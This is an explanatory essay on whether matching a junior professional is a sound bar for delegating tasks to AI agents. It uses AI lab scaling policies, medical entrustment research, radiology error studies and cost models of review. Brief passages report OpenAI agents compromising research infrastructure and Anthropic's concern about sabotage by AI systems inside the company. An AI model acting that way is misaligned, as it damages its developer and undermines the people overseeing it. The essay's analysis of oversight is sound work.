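# Is matching a junior professional the right threshold for delegating to AI agents?

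## What it means to use a junior professional as the bar

AI agents are software systems that use AI models to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing code, processing invoices, searching records and drafting reports. Companies and AI laboratories often describe an agent by the human worker it equals, frequently a junior one such as an intern or an entry-level researcher. The junior threshold turns this comparison into a rule that an organization may hand a task to an AI once the AI performs it as well as an early-career professional.

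Firms give real work to juniors and put up with their mistakes, so refusing the same work to an equally accurate AI looks inconsistent. But a firm usually also gives the junior a supervisor, and the client receives their combined work. Whether a junior professional is the right bar therefore depends on how results change when people and AI systems work together, and on whether a supervisor can catch an AI's mistakes as readily as a junior's. The answer already affects a good deal of work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were working six hours for every hour worked by employees.

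### Terms

Delegation means letting an AI system complete a task and act on the result, whether or not a person reviews it later. An insurer delegates when an AI agent reads a claim, approves it and pays it, even if an auditor samples the payments at the end of the month. Assistance means the AI advises and a person decides, as when the agent recommends a payment and a claims handler accepts or rejects it.

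Joint performance is the quality of the final outcome when a person and an AI both contribute. If the handler and the agent together settle 88 of 100 claims correctly, their joint performance is 88%. Augmentation means that the person does better with AI than alone, as the handler does here if he or she would have settled only 80 claims correctly without the agent. Complementarity means that the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. If the agent would have settled 91 claims correctly by itself, the pair's 88 is augmentation without complementarity, and the insurer would have had more claims settled correctly by using the agent alone.

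Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's suggestion, or its silence, instead of checking the evidence. For example, a handler might pass a forged receipt because the agent didn't flag it. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely because it has usually been right, as when the handler stops opening the attached documents after six months without a bad recommendation.

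### Who compares AI with junior staff

The most exact wording of the comparison is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds was an AI able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". If a model reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to protect the model's weights, its numerical parameters, to a standard meant to stop non-state attackers. It would also have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend and explaining how the company had reduced those risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic's main concern at this level was sabotage by AI systems working inside the company.

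Under this threshold, a model matching a junior researcher was thus a reason for Anthropic to add safeguards, not permission to delegate. People discussing staffing usually use the junior threshold in nearly the opposite way. In the same policy, Anthropic also asked whether a model could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state biological weapons program. In that test the model helps the juniors, whereas the researcher threshold concerned replacing junior researchers.

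Anthropic found the researcher threshold hard to apply. In February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Anthropic struggled to judge whether the model could do its researchers' work even though it had full access to the model and employed the researchers who served as the baseline.

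Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* pointed out that the new version merged two thresholds for automated AI research into one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year. It also dropped the commitment to write an affirmative case, though it kept a "strong argument" for safety as a recommendation to the whole industry. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set out two ways of meeting the threshold. Either the models could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress would have to accelerate to double its expected rate, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) tightened the second route by requiring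 that progress also run at double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The policy no longer uses a junior researcher as the bar, and its first route compares the models with the company's whole research staff instead.

OpenAI made the comparison a product goal. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported that in October 2025 chief executive Sam Altman announced the company's aim to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. By "research intern" it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction,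 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction is a substantial part of this definition. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully over the preceding six months and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention.

Some statements go further and favor AI over junior staff. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information in July 2026 that he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. Other employers compare agents to junior staff to describe how to supervise them. According to Fortune (2026), treating an agent like an intern means giving it context, inspecting its work closely, correcting its mistakes and gradually widening its responsibilities. Used this way, the word "intern" is a reason to check the agent's work and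 gives little information about its accuracy. Describing AI as staff is already common. In a survey of 1,261 human resources and finance managers reported by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, 31% said they frame AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on organizational or work charts.

### How much an organization hands over

Delegation comes in degrees, and an agent's skill does not determine the degree. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to act without the user's involvement. The essay sorts agents into five levels by the role the user keeps.

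| Role of the user | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request and suggests next steps | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan, divides the tasks, takes over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Gives feedback and preferences, often without direct control |
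| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies passwords, confirms or rejects proposed actions |
| Observer | Plans, decides and acts alone | Reads activity logs and can shut the agent off |

An operator receives assistance, an observer has delegated completely, and the roles in between mix the two, much like the graded supervision of medical trainees. The essay mainly claims that developers can choose the level separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a weak one may safely run alone on a simple and narrow task. If that is right, being "as good as a junior" doesn't by itself determine which row of the table a system belongs in.

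The essay also proposes testing for the least human help an agent needs to do a task. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds help step by step, from simple approvals to advice and closer collaboration, until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. For an organization deciding how to staff a task, this is arguably more useful than comparing the agent to some grade of employee, but it requires the helper in the test to behave like the helper at work. The essay notes that approvers may not, because they may lose interest and begin to rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes.

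### What the comparison leaves open

Anyone who uses a junior professional as the threshold has to decide which one. Anthropic's baseline was an entry-level, "remote-only" researcher at Anthropic, who is presumably stronger than the average new graduate and does no work that requires being in the building. OpenAI uses the label "intern," but it measures the length of the intern's tasks by how long they would take a skilled researcher. The same AI could match a typical first-year employee at one firm and fall well short of one at another.

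Benchmarks for agents mostly report some version of average accuracy, which can conceal rare but serious failures. OpenAI found that its agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July 2026, counting only the tasks whose outcome it could establish. In July the company also discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. An event like that would barely change a success rate. A firm limits the damage juniors can do by controlling what they can access, and an agent with wider access can do more harm at the same average accuracy.

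The measurement should also include the cost of running the AI and the time people spend checking its work. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay. Attention may be the scarcer resource. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An AI that is as accurate as a junior but produces fifty times as much work is not equivalent to a junior for the person who must review it.

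The last open question is what would happen without the AI. A small charity with nobody to read its contracts may gain from an AI that is clearly worse than a junior lawyer, because it would otherwise sign them unread. A law firm where a partner reviews each junior's work may lose by switching to an AI that equals the junior, if the partner's review also stops. The alternative to using AI also changes over time. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, according to a company study reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of the company's machine-learning managers said that they had cut hiring because of AI. These figures suggest that an employer who acts on the junior threshold for long enough may have few juniors left to compare the AI with, and fewer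 people on the way to becoming reviewers. They do not mean that Anthropic dismissed its juniors, since the company was growing quickly throughout.

### Equal accuracy, unequal outcomes

Even when everyone agrees on the baseline and the measure, an AI can match a junior professional's accuracy and still leave more errors after review. In an invented example, a junior and an AI each handle the same 100 cases, and each gets 90 right. A senior reviewer checks every answer and never changes a right one to a wrong one. The reviewer catches 7 of the junior's 10 errors but only 3 of the AI's, so 3 cases remain wrong with the junior and 7 with the AI.

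If *a* is the share of cases that are right before review and *c* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, the share right after review is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c*. If the reviewer catches 3 in 10 of the AI's errors, the AI would need to be right in about 96 of 100 cases before review to match the junior's final 97. But an AI that is right in only 80 cases before review would finish with 98, above the junior's 97, if its errors were so conspicuous that the reviewer caught 18 of the 20.

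Catch rates could plausibly differ, because a senior who has trained many juniors knows where they slip, and a junior can say which answers felt doubtful. Some evidence suggests that the description of the worker may also matter on its own. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave the managers from the survey above identical documents with planted errors and told them that the drafts were written by an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. Overall, the label made no statistically significant difference. But among managers whose organizations already list AI agents on their charts, those who believed an AI employee had written the drafts caught 16% fewer errors than those who believed an AI tool had, a drop of 7 percentage points. They also asked for more review and took less responsibility for the result. The figures imply that this group caught fewer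 than half of the errors even under the "tool" label, well below the 7 in 10 of the invented reviewer. The paper is a preliminary draft and the effect appears only in a subgroup, so it needs replication. If it holds up, calling an AI a junior colleague could lower the catch rate on which the comparison with a junior depends.

The example's assumption that the reviewer does no harm was also generous. Suppose the reviewer catches 3 of the AI's errors but wrongly overturns 4 of its 90 correct answers. Then 89 cases end up right, one fewer than if nobody had checked the AI.

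## How medicine decides when a junior may work unsupervised

Anyone who calls an AI "as good as a junior" relies on an earlier judgment about what juniors can do alone. Many employers never write that judgment down, but teaching hospitals often do because their juniors treat patients while still in training. These hospitals consider more than the accuracy of a trainee's work.

### One task at a time

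In 2005, Olle ten Cate, an education researcher at University Medical Center Utrecht, proposed dividing a doctor's job into entrustable professional activities, a framework many medical programs have since adopted. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) defines one as a unit of professional practice that a program can fully entrust to a trainee who has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. Examples include performing appendectomies, managing patients with cataract and requesting organ donation. Full entrustment means delegating the activity to the trainee without a second check, so a diagnosis that a supervisor always reviews before anyone acts on it doesn't qualify.

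Ten Cate and Taylor call the list of activities "a job description, not a person description". A program doesn't ask whether a trainee is a competent doctor in general. It gives the trainee one of five levels for each activity:

1. The trainee only observes.
2. The trainee does the task with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee does the task with a supervisor quickly available.
4. The trainee works unsupervised.
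5. The trainee supervises more junior trainees.

A trainee can be at different levels for different activities. In an illustration by ten Cate and Taylor, a trainee halfway through a four-year program supervises others on one activity, works alone on a second, and still needs a supervisor in the room for a third. An AI that matches this trainee could therefore warrant almost any degree of freedom, depending on the task.

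Skill alone would not predict which tasks hospitals let juniors do with less supervision. *Implementing a logbook on entrustable professional activities in the final year* describes a German pilot in which supervisors regularly let final-year students admit patients under indirect supervision, but only one of four hospitals let them handle discharges. Supervisors at the other three felt uncomfortable because doctors give patients important information and plan further treatment at discharge. *Barriers to achieving graduated responsibility*, a study of American pathology training, found that almost all programs let residents, qualified doctors training in a specialty, draft diagnoses with only light oversight. No program gave them the same freedom to sign and issue reports, which takes much the same knowledge as drafting but commits the hospital.

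### Who decides, and on what evidence

A single supervisor makes many of these decisions during a shift, for example by telling a resident to admit a patient and review the case in the morning. Ten Cate and Taylor call these ad hoc decisions. The decision to grant standing permission, which they call summative, needs more evidence, and a clinical competency committee usually weighs it. The committee may draw on direct observations, conversations about cases, patient records and tests. At Utrecht's medical school, students need two discussions and two observations, all recent and satisfactory, for most of the smaller activities.

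The guide warns against treating such counts as an automatic pass. One rule held that trainees were ready to perform colonoscopies alone after 140 supervised procedures, but a study that ten Cate and Taylor cite found that every trainee reached a 90% success rate only after 500. Permission can also lapse if the doctor stops practicing the activity, and a doctor who moves to a hospital with more complex patients may temporarily need supervision again.

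Committees also look for qualities that a test of accuracy doesn't measure. Ten Cate's *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016) lists four conditions for trust: ability, integrity, reliability and humility, which includes knowing one's limits and asking for help. A supervisor might probe humility by asking, "what will you do when you don't know what to do?" The decision also depends on the supervisor, the situation, the task and the relationship between trainee and supervisor, according to *Entrustment Decision-Making in Clinical Training* (Ten Cate, Hart and colleagues, 2016).

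This is a useful model for delegating to AI, but medical supervisors don't always follow it in everyday practice. According to *It does not have to be either or!*, an article on assessing medical competence, supervisors usually entrust tasks without comprehensive structured observation, and researchers regard the decisions as subjective. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* adds that ad hoc decisions are often implicit and follow the needs of the service. For example, a resident may work alone at 3 a.m. partly because nobody else is there.

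### What residents miss overnight

Radiology has unusually good records of junior performance. Many teaching hospitals delegate the overnight scans to a resident. Emergency doctors act on the resident's preliminary report, and a senior radiologist reviews the same scans later. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* describes what can go wrong. A resident reads a head scan as normal, the emergency doctor sends the patient home with a diagnosis of benign headache, and up to 36 hours later the senior radiologist finds bleeding in the brain.

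*Radiology resident preliminary reporting in an independent call environment* (Weinberg, Richter and colleagues, 2015) covered 93 residents over about four years. Senior faculty scored 135,902 of the residents' reports and recorded a major discrepancy in 1.7%, ranging from 0.6% for ultrasound to 3.7% for MRI. Two other large American studies also found low rates: *Radiology resident interpretations of on call imaging studies* (Cooper, Goodhartz and colleagues, 2008) and *On-Call Radiology Resident Discrepancies* (Mellnick, Raptis and colleagues, 2016). Two small studies of complex scans found higher rates. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) came from a British trauma center, and *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* covered only CT.

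| Study | Examinations reviewed | Any discrepancy | Serious discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 141,381 | 4.3% | 1.0% "major" |
| Weinberg and colleagues | 135,902 | – | 1.7% "major" |
| Mellnick and colleagues | 153,420 | 1.4% | 0.007% "critical" |
| Dean and colleagues | 993 | 14.5% | 1.8% "major"; 5.6% could have changed treatment |
| *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* | 1,250 | 14% | 6% "major" |

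The table can't be used to calculate a single error rate for juniors, because the studies define a serious error differently and cover different mixes of scans. The large studies suggest that matching a radiology resident is a demanding standard, and that an AI that met it on these measures would come close to matching the resident's supervisor. Weinberg and colleagues judged the residents' discrepancies to be within the range of variation among faculty reports, and Cooper and colleagues found a rate of major errors similar to published rates for senior radiologists.

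Two years later, Dean and colleagues checked the records of patients with discrepant reports and found no documented harm. They thought the consultants' prompt review the next morning might explain this. But in Mellnick and colleagues' data, 502 patients had already left the hospital when a radiologist found the discrepancy, and the department lost track of 8% of those whose findings were not time-dependent. Morning review works when someone can still reverse the night's decisions, which may not be possible after an AI agent has sent a payment or deleted a database.

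These rates count only the errors that a senior radiologist noticed and chose to record. *Attending Radiologist Variability and Its Effect on Radiology Resident Discrepancy Rates* found that seniors differed so widely in how readily they issued a discrepancy that directly comparing residents' rates is unlikely to reflect their true performance. In the earlier notation, a discrepancy rate measures (1 − *a*) × *c* rather than 1 − *a*. The invented junior and AI were equally accurate before review, but their discrepancy rates would be 7% and 3%. The AI would appear to make fewer than half as many errors because its errors were harder to spot.

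### A trial of closer supervision

Finn, Metlay and colleagues tested whether more review would reduce the harm further in a randomized trial published in 2018. The trial ran for nine months and included 22 senior physicians on the general medical service of a large academic hospital. In random order, each physician spent two weeks joining the residents' daily rounds on patients already admitted and two weeks following the standard arrangement, which was to discuss those patients with the team and examine them separately.

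Among the 1,259 patients analysed, residents' teams made 107.6 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision and 91.1 under closer supervision. The difference of about 15% was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Finn added in Physician's Weekly's *Effects of increased inpatient attending physician supervision* that deaths, transfers to intensive care and length of stay did not differ significantly either. With a senior physician present, first-year residents spoke less on rounds, and the share who felt autonomous fell from 91% to 72%. All 20 senior physicians who answered rated the quality of care highly when they joined rounds, compared with 16 of 20 when they didn't.

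A 15% reduction in errors would matter to patients, but the trial was too small to confirm it or rule it out. PSNet's *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* noted that the trial evaluated only direct, in-person supervision. Ciarkowski, a hospital physician who summarized the trial for The Hospitalist, noted that it took place at a single center that emphasizes residents' autonomy. Both groups also had substantial supervision, so the trial can't show that residents would be safe without any. It does suggest that an organization shouldn't assume more hours of oversight will reduce errors proportionally, or treat supervisors' satisfaction as proof that oversight works.

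### Applying entrustment to AI

*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2025 paper by Gin, O'Sullivan, ten Cate and colleagues, extends entrustment to AI tools. It proposes judging a tool for a particular task by its ability (doing the task accurately), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). The result would place the tool on an entrustment scale designed for AI. The paper considers tasks in medical education, such as screening medical school applications and appraising the quality of teachers' feedback. It does not test whether the method leads to better decisions.

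The three characteristics come from a model by Mayer and colleagues of how people judge one another's trustworthiness. *Visual analysis of trustworthiness studies* describes benevolence in that model as the trustee's perceived willingness to act in the other party's best interests. Gin and colleagues' version includes ethical alignment, which an evaluator can at least partly test without settling whether a tool has intentions. The three headings leave out humility, one of ten Cate's four conditions for trainees. The omission matters because knowing when to stop and ask is much of what makes it safe to leave a junior alone.

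A later framework for emergency medicine education, *SCALES-AI*, adds equity, and its top rating allows full autonomy only for low-stakes tasks. It requires a new assessment when the model, the prompt, the source material or the relevant guidelines change, or when performance drifts.

For patient care, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) would make matching a human the first step. An AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work under supervision, with clinicians reviewing its cases, before receiving a renewable license for defined tasks in a particular setting. For a new doctor, too, passing the exams leads into a supervised residency. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026)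 would also widen a model's authority only as evidence accumulates, and it rejects the idea that acceptable quality entitles a model to more autonomy.

Utah is trying a staged approach with Doctronic, a company whose AI handles requests to renew prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the pilot is in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner must authorize every request. The state's medical licensing board still asked for the program to be suspended, as ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reported. The state's AI office replied that physicians were reviewing every recommendation and that the system could not start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances.

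### Where an AI differs from a junior

The Utah pilot shows that an AI can escalate cases to a physician, but reviewing the cases it doesn't escalate reveals more about its judgment than counting its escalations. The system escalated 28% of cases and recommended renewal in the other 72%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They therefore disagreed with the AI in roughly 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, none of which it had escalated. Not all of these were necessarily AI errors, since the State of Utah reported in a presentation that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. The sample was also small, and the company's own physicians did the reviewing.

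*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, cites substantial evidence that trainees, too, overestimate their competence, especially early on. The analogy holds here, because both juniors and AI systems need an outside check on when they ask for help. But a supervisor who works with a resident for months can learn when that resident tends to be overconfident. A reviewer who sees only an AI's finished output has less chance to learn this about the AI.

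Learning from correction seems a clearer advantage for the junior, but the radiology records support this only modestly. Weinberg and colleagues found that the rate of major discrepancies fell from 1.8% among the least experienced residents to 1.5% among the most experienced. Cooper and colleagues found almost no change in major errors, and Mellnick and colleagues found that the overall discrepancy rate rose with seniority, from 1.31% to 1.88%. Senior residents may read harder scans, which would hide some of their improvement. Even so, these figures don't justify assuming that a junior's errors will soon disappear.

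Unlike a resident, an AI retains a reviewer's correction only if someone adds it to the system's instructions or memory, or if the developer uses it in training. The correction can then reach every user at once, whereas each new class of residents has to learn the same lesson again. A new version of the model can also behave differently on tasks the old one handled well, so for entrustment, a major update is a bit like replacing an experienced resident with a new one whose record nobody has checked.

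Accountability is harder to transfer to an AI. Ten Cate describes entrustment as recognizing a trainee's ability, right and duty to act. A resident knows that ignoring a warning sign can lead to questions from colleagues, lost privileges or a damaged career. An organization can switch an AI off but can't make it answerable in the same way, so the duty falls on people and institutions. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose that the institution deploying the AI carry real responsibility. An employer who replaces a junior with an equally accurate AI therefore also has to decide who takes the junior's share of the blame.

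### Errors that reviewers miss and errors that repeat

Seniors' knowledge of where juniors slip explains only part of radiology's success in catching mistakes. In Dean and colleagues' study, 45 of the 56 discrepancies that could have changed treatment were findings the resident had not mentioned. A consultant could hardly have found them by looking for weak reasoning in the report, and had to look at the scan. This kind of review protects against omissions by humans or AI, but it repeats much of the original work. A manager who reads only an agent's summary loses that protection.

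Reading the output may be an especially unreliable way to check it when a language model wrote it. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed erroneous answers from language models. The paper also points out that these systems reveal little of the reasoning behind their answers. The study tested students, so it doesn't show how often experienced physicians would miss such errors, but it casts doubt on plans to have juniors check AI.

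Copies of one model also tend to fail together. If 50 clinics each employ a junior, and each junior independently has a 2% chance of having a dangerous blind spot, one clinic is affected on average, and the chance that six or more are affected is below one in a thousand. If all 50 instead use the same AI, with the same 2% chance, the average is still one clinic, but there is a 2% chance that all 50 are affected at once. The real difference is smaller, because juniors share some blind spots from common textbooks and teachers, and clinics may configure the same AI differently. Even so, an AI that matches juniors' average accuracy can pose a greater risk to a hospital chain, an insurer or a regulator. A second opinion from another copy of the same model is also less useful than one from another doctor.

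### More testing and no fatigue

Defenders of delegation can reply that hospitals know very little about how often an individual junior makes the gravest errors. The average graduating resident in Weinberg and colleagues' study had 2,746 scored reports. At a 1.7% rate of major discrepancies, that record would contain about 47 of them, enough to estimate the resident's rate to within about half a percentage point. Critical discrepancies are much rarer. Mellnick and colleagues found 10 in 153,420 examinations, or about one in 15,000. At that rate, most residents would graduate without one on record, and a program couldn't tell a resident who made these errors twice as often as average from one who never made them.

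A developer can test an AI on 150,000 archived scans before using it on patients, and repeat the test after every update. An AI with the residents' critical error rate would make only about ten critical errors in that test, but that is still far more evidence than any residency program has about one trainee. Every copy of the AI has the same faults, which is an advantage here because one large test covers every copy. A developer can also test the AI on rare and dangerous cases that a resident might not see in years of training.

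An AI doesn't get tired, either. Ruutiainen, Durand and colleagues found more major discrepancies when residents had worked more than 10 consecutive hours overnight (*Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents*, 2013). Dean and colleagues found no significant pattern by hour of the night, though their study was far smaller than the main American ones. Not tiring is therefore probably a real advantage for an AI, but its size is uncertain, and the person who reviews the AI's work still gets tired.

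This is a strong argument for testing AI more thoroughly than juniors, but a large test helps only as far as it resembles the job. Bergman uses the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, to argue that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good performance on a hospital's own patients. Testing the AI on an archive of scans also can't show whether the local reviewer will notice its mistakes. The hospital would have to test the AI and its reviewers together to find out, including on cases it knows the AI gets wrong.

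## Mathematical models of when AI help improves a decision

After a hospital tests an AI together with its reviewers, it still has to decide whether the results justify using the AI. Mathematical models show which numbers the hospital needs for that decision and how much each one matters, but they can't supply the numbers. The right threshold depends on whether the AI acts alone, a person checks its work, or a person decides after seeing its advice.

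### The price of an error

The simplest case is delegation without review. The expected cost of a task is the cost of doing it plus the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error. Suppose a junior costs $50 a task and errs in 8% of cases, while an AI costs $2 and errs in 12%. If an error costs *L* dollars, the junior costs 50 + 0.08*L* per task and the AI costs 2 + 0.12*L*. The AI saves $48 a task but makes 4 more errors per 100 tasks, so it is cheaper overall if an error costs less than 48 / 0.04 = $1,200. A firm could reasonably let this AI sort expense receipts, but not file tax returns if each error brings a $5,000 penalty.

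*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025), a paper on the adoption of AI agents, uses the same comparison to calculate a required reliability. An option's reliability must be at least that of the alternative, plus the option's extra cost per task divided by the cost of a failure. The paper compares agents with chatbots, but the rule also works for juniors. Here the AI costs $48 less per task than the junior, who is 92% reliable, so it needs a reliability of 92% − 48/*L*, where *L* is the cost of an error in dollars. That is 44% when an error costs $100, 88% at $1,200 and 91.5% at $10,000. A cheaper AI can therefore be less reliable than the junior, but only slightly less when errors are expensive. If the AI costs more than the junior, perhaps because someone spends an hour checking each result, it must be more reliable than the junior.

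The calculation assumes that the AI's errors cost the same as the junior's. If the AI's average error costs twice as much, the AI is cheaper only when a junior's error costs less than $300. An employer should check this assumption, because graders in the GDPval benchmark, discussed below, judged a small share of an AI's failures catastrophic.

### Adding a reviewer

Review costs money and removes some of the errors. Suppose producing the work costs *p*, reviewing it costs *v* and redoing it after a caught error costs *r*. With *a* (the share right before review) and *c* (the share of errors caught) as before, the expected cost per task is

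*p* + *v* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *c*) × *L*

Review is worthwhile when *v* is less than (1 − *a*) × *c* × (*L* − *r*), which is the share of tasks in which the reviewer catches an error multiplied by the saving from each error caught.

Suppose review costs $24 a task, redoing a task costs $50, and the redone work is always right. The table shows the range of error costs where each arrangement is cheapest.

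| Cheapest arrangement | If the reviewer catches 70% of both workers' errors | If the reviewer catches 70% of the junior's errors but 30% of the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| AI without review | Below $336 | Below $717 |
| AI with review | $336 to $3,883 | $717 to $817 |
| Junior with review | Above $3,883 | Above $817 |

If the reviewer catches both workers' errors equally well, review makes the less accurate AI worth using for much costlier tasks, because only 1.2 of its 4 extra errors per 100 tasks get through. If the AI's errors are harder to spot than the junior's, the junior becomes the better choice at $817. Each worker's accuracy is the same in both columns, so the almost fivefold difference in the switching point comes only from the reviewer's catch rate.

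OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar formula to tasks from 44 occupations. It considers an expert who asks a model for the finished work, reviews it, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If we ignore the few minutes the model takes, the expert saves time on average when the model's work is good enough in more than 109/404, or 27%, of cases.

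The researchers counted a model's work as good enough when graders preferred it to an expert's. GPT-4o, released in 2024, won 12.5% of its comparisons and would have slowed experts to 0.87 times their unaided speed. GPT-5 won 39% and would have made them 1.12 times as fast. Newer models change the win rate, but the 27% bar depends only on how long the task and the review take. These experts had 14 years of experience on average, so an AI could save a veteran time even if graders preferred the veteran's work in most comparisons.

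This low bar depends on the reviewer catching every unacceptable result. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that any real review misses something, and that GDPval did not measure the errors left afterward. Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge that their calculation omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes. By their formula, GPT-5 saved about $54 a task, so one missed mistake costing more than $54,000 would cancel the savings from 1,000 tasks. Among the GPT-5 deliverables that lost to an expert's, graders rated about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

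### When to stop checking

An expert who spends 109 minutes reviewing each result can work at most 3.7 times as fast as without AI, even if the AI makes no mistakes. Saving more time requires reviewing faster or not at all. Lijo models review as a search in which each extra minute is a little less likely to turn up an error. In this model, checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate exceeds the average time needed to find an error divided by the time saved by catching it. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600, then catching it saves 590 minutes and the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

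This calculation does not use the junior's error rate, so an AI as accurate as a junior may still need checking if its errors are serious, and a less accurate one may need none if its errors are trivial. The employer also has to know the AI's error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below the 0.85% threshold, an employer would need to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. If a missed error wasted only an hour, the threshold would rise to 10% and 29 error-free drafts would be enough.

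Above the threshold, a reviewer in the model who knows the AI's error rate and checks for the best length of time misses an error in 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI errs in 2% of drafts or 30%. A better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate until it is good enough to go unchecked. The exact result depends on how quickly checking finds errors, and Lijo's simulations with other search patterns didn't reproduce it.

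The prediction that too much trust makes work faster but worse is more robust, since it held in all of those simulations. In the example, a reviewer who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of checking per task, but the errors that get through turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who thinks the AI errs ten times as often as it does wastes only about 7 minutes.

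Lijo tested this prediction by giving an AI reviewer 40 financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told it the true rate, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it often skipped checking and passed 9 briefs with a wrong figure. This shows that a misleading description of a worker's skill can spoil a review even when the reviewer is able to find the errors. The test doesn't show how people would behave, because it covered only one AI model, whose instructions stated the costs of checking.

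### When the reviewer pays for the checking

The models so far assume that the reviewer wants whatever is best for the employer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, instead consider a worker for whom checking takes effort, while errors mostly hurt the employer. The worker can do the task alone, use an AI's work unchecked, or check the AI's work and redo anything they find wrong.

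If the AI's success rate is *a*, the worker catches a share *c* of its errors, and the worker's own success rate is *w*, the success rate with checking is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *w*. A worker who is right in 92% of cases would get better results with an AI that is right in 88% if they caught more than 36% of its errors, but would do better alone if they caught fewer.

However, workers may not choose the arrangement that gives the best results, because delegating also saves them effort. Suppose, using the paper's illustrative values, that a worker is right 75% of the time and is poor at checking. A correct result is worth 14 units more to the worker than a wrong one, and doing the task takes 1 unit of effort. If the AI is right 65% of the time, delegating would lose the worker 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 units through lower accuracy, which is more than the effort saved, so the worker does the task. If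 the AI improves to 70%, the loss falls to 0.7 units and the worker delegates. The AI's improvement therefore lowers the share of correct results from 75% to 70%.

In the basic model, a worker delegates either everything or nothing, so two workers with almost the same skill at checking can behave completely differently. The paper finds that adding a penalty that grows with the amount delegated makes the change from one to the other gradual but doesn't remove the underlying problem. The paper also fits the model to one radiologist's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The radiologist got 17 cases fully right alone, the AI got 14, and the radiologist with the AI got 15 while spending about a third less time. This fits the pattern of faster and slightly worse work, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

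### Advice that repeats what the person knows

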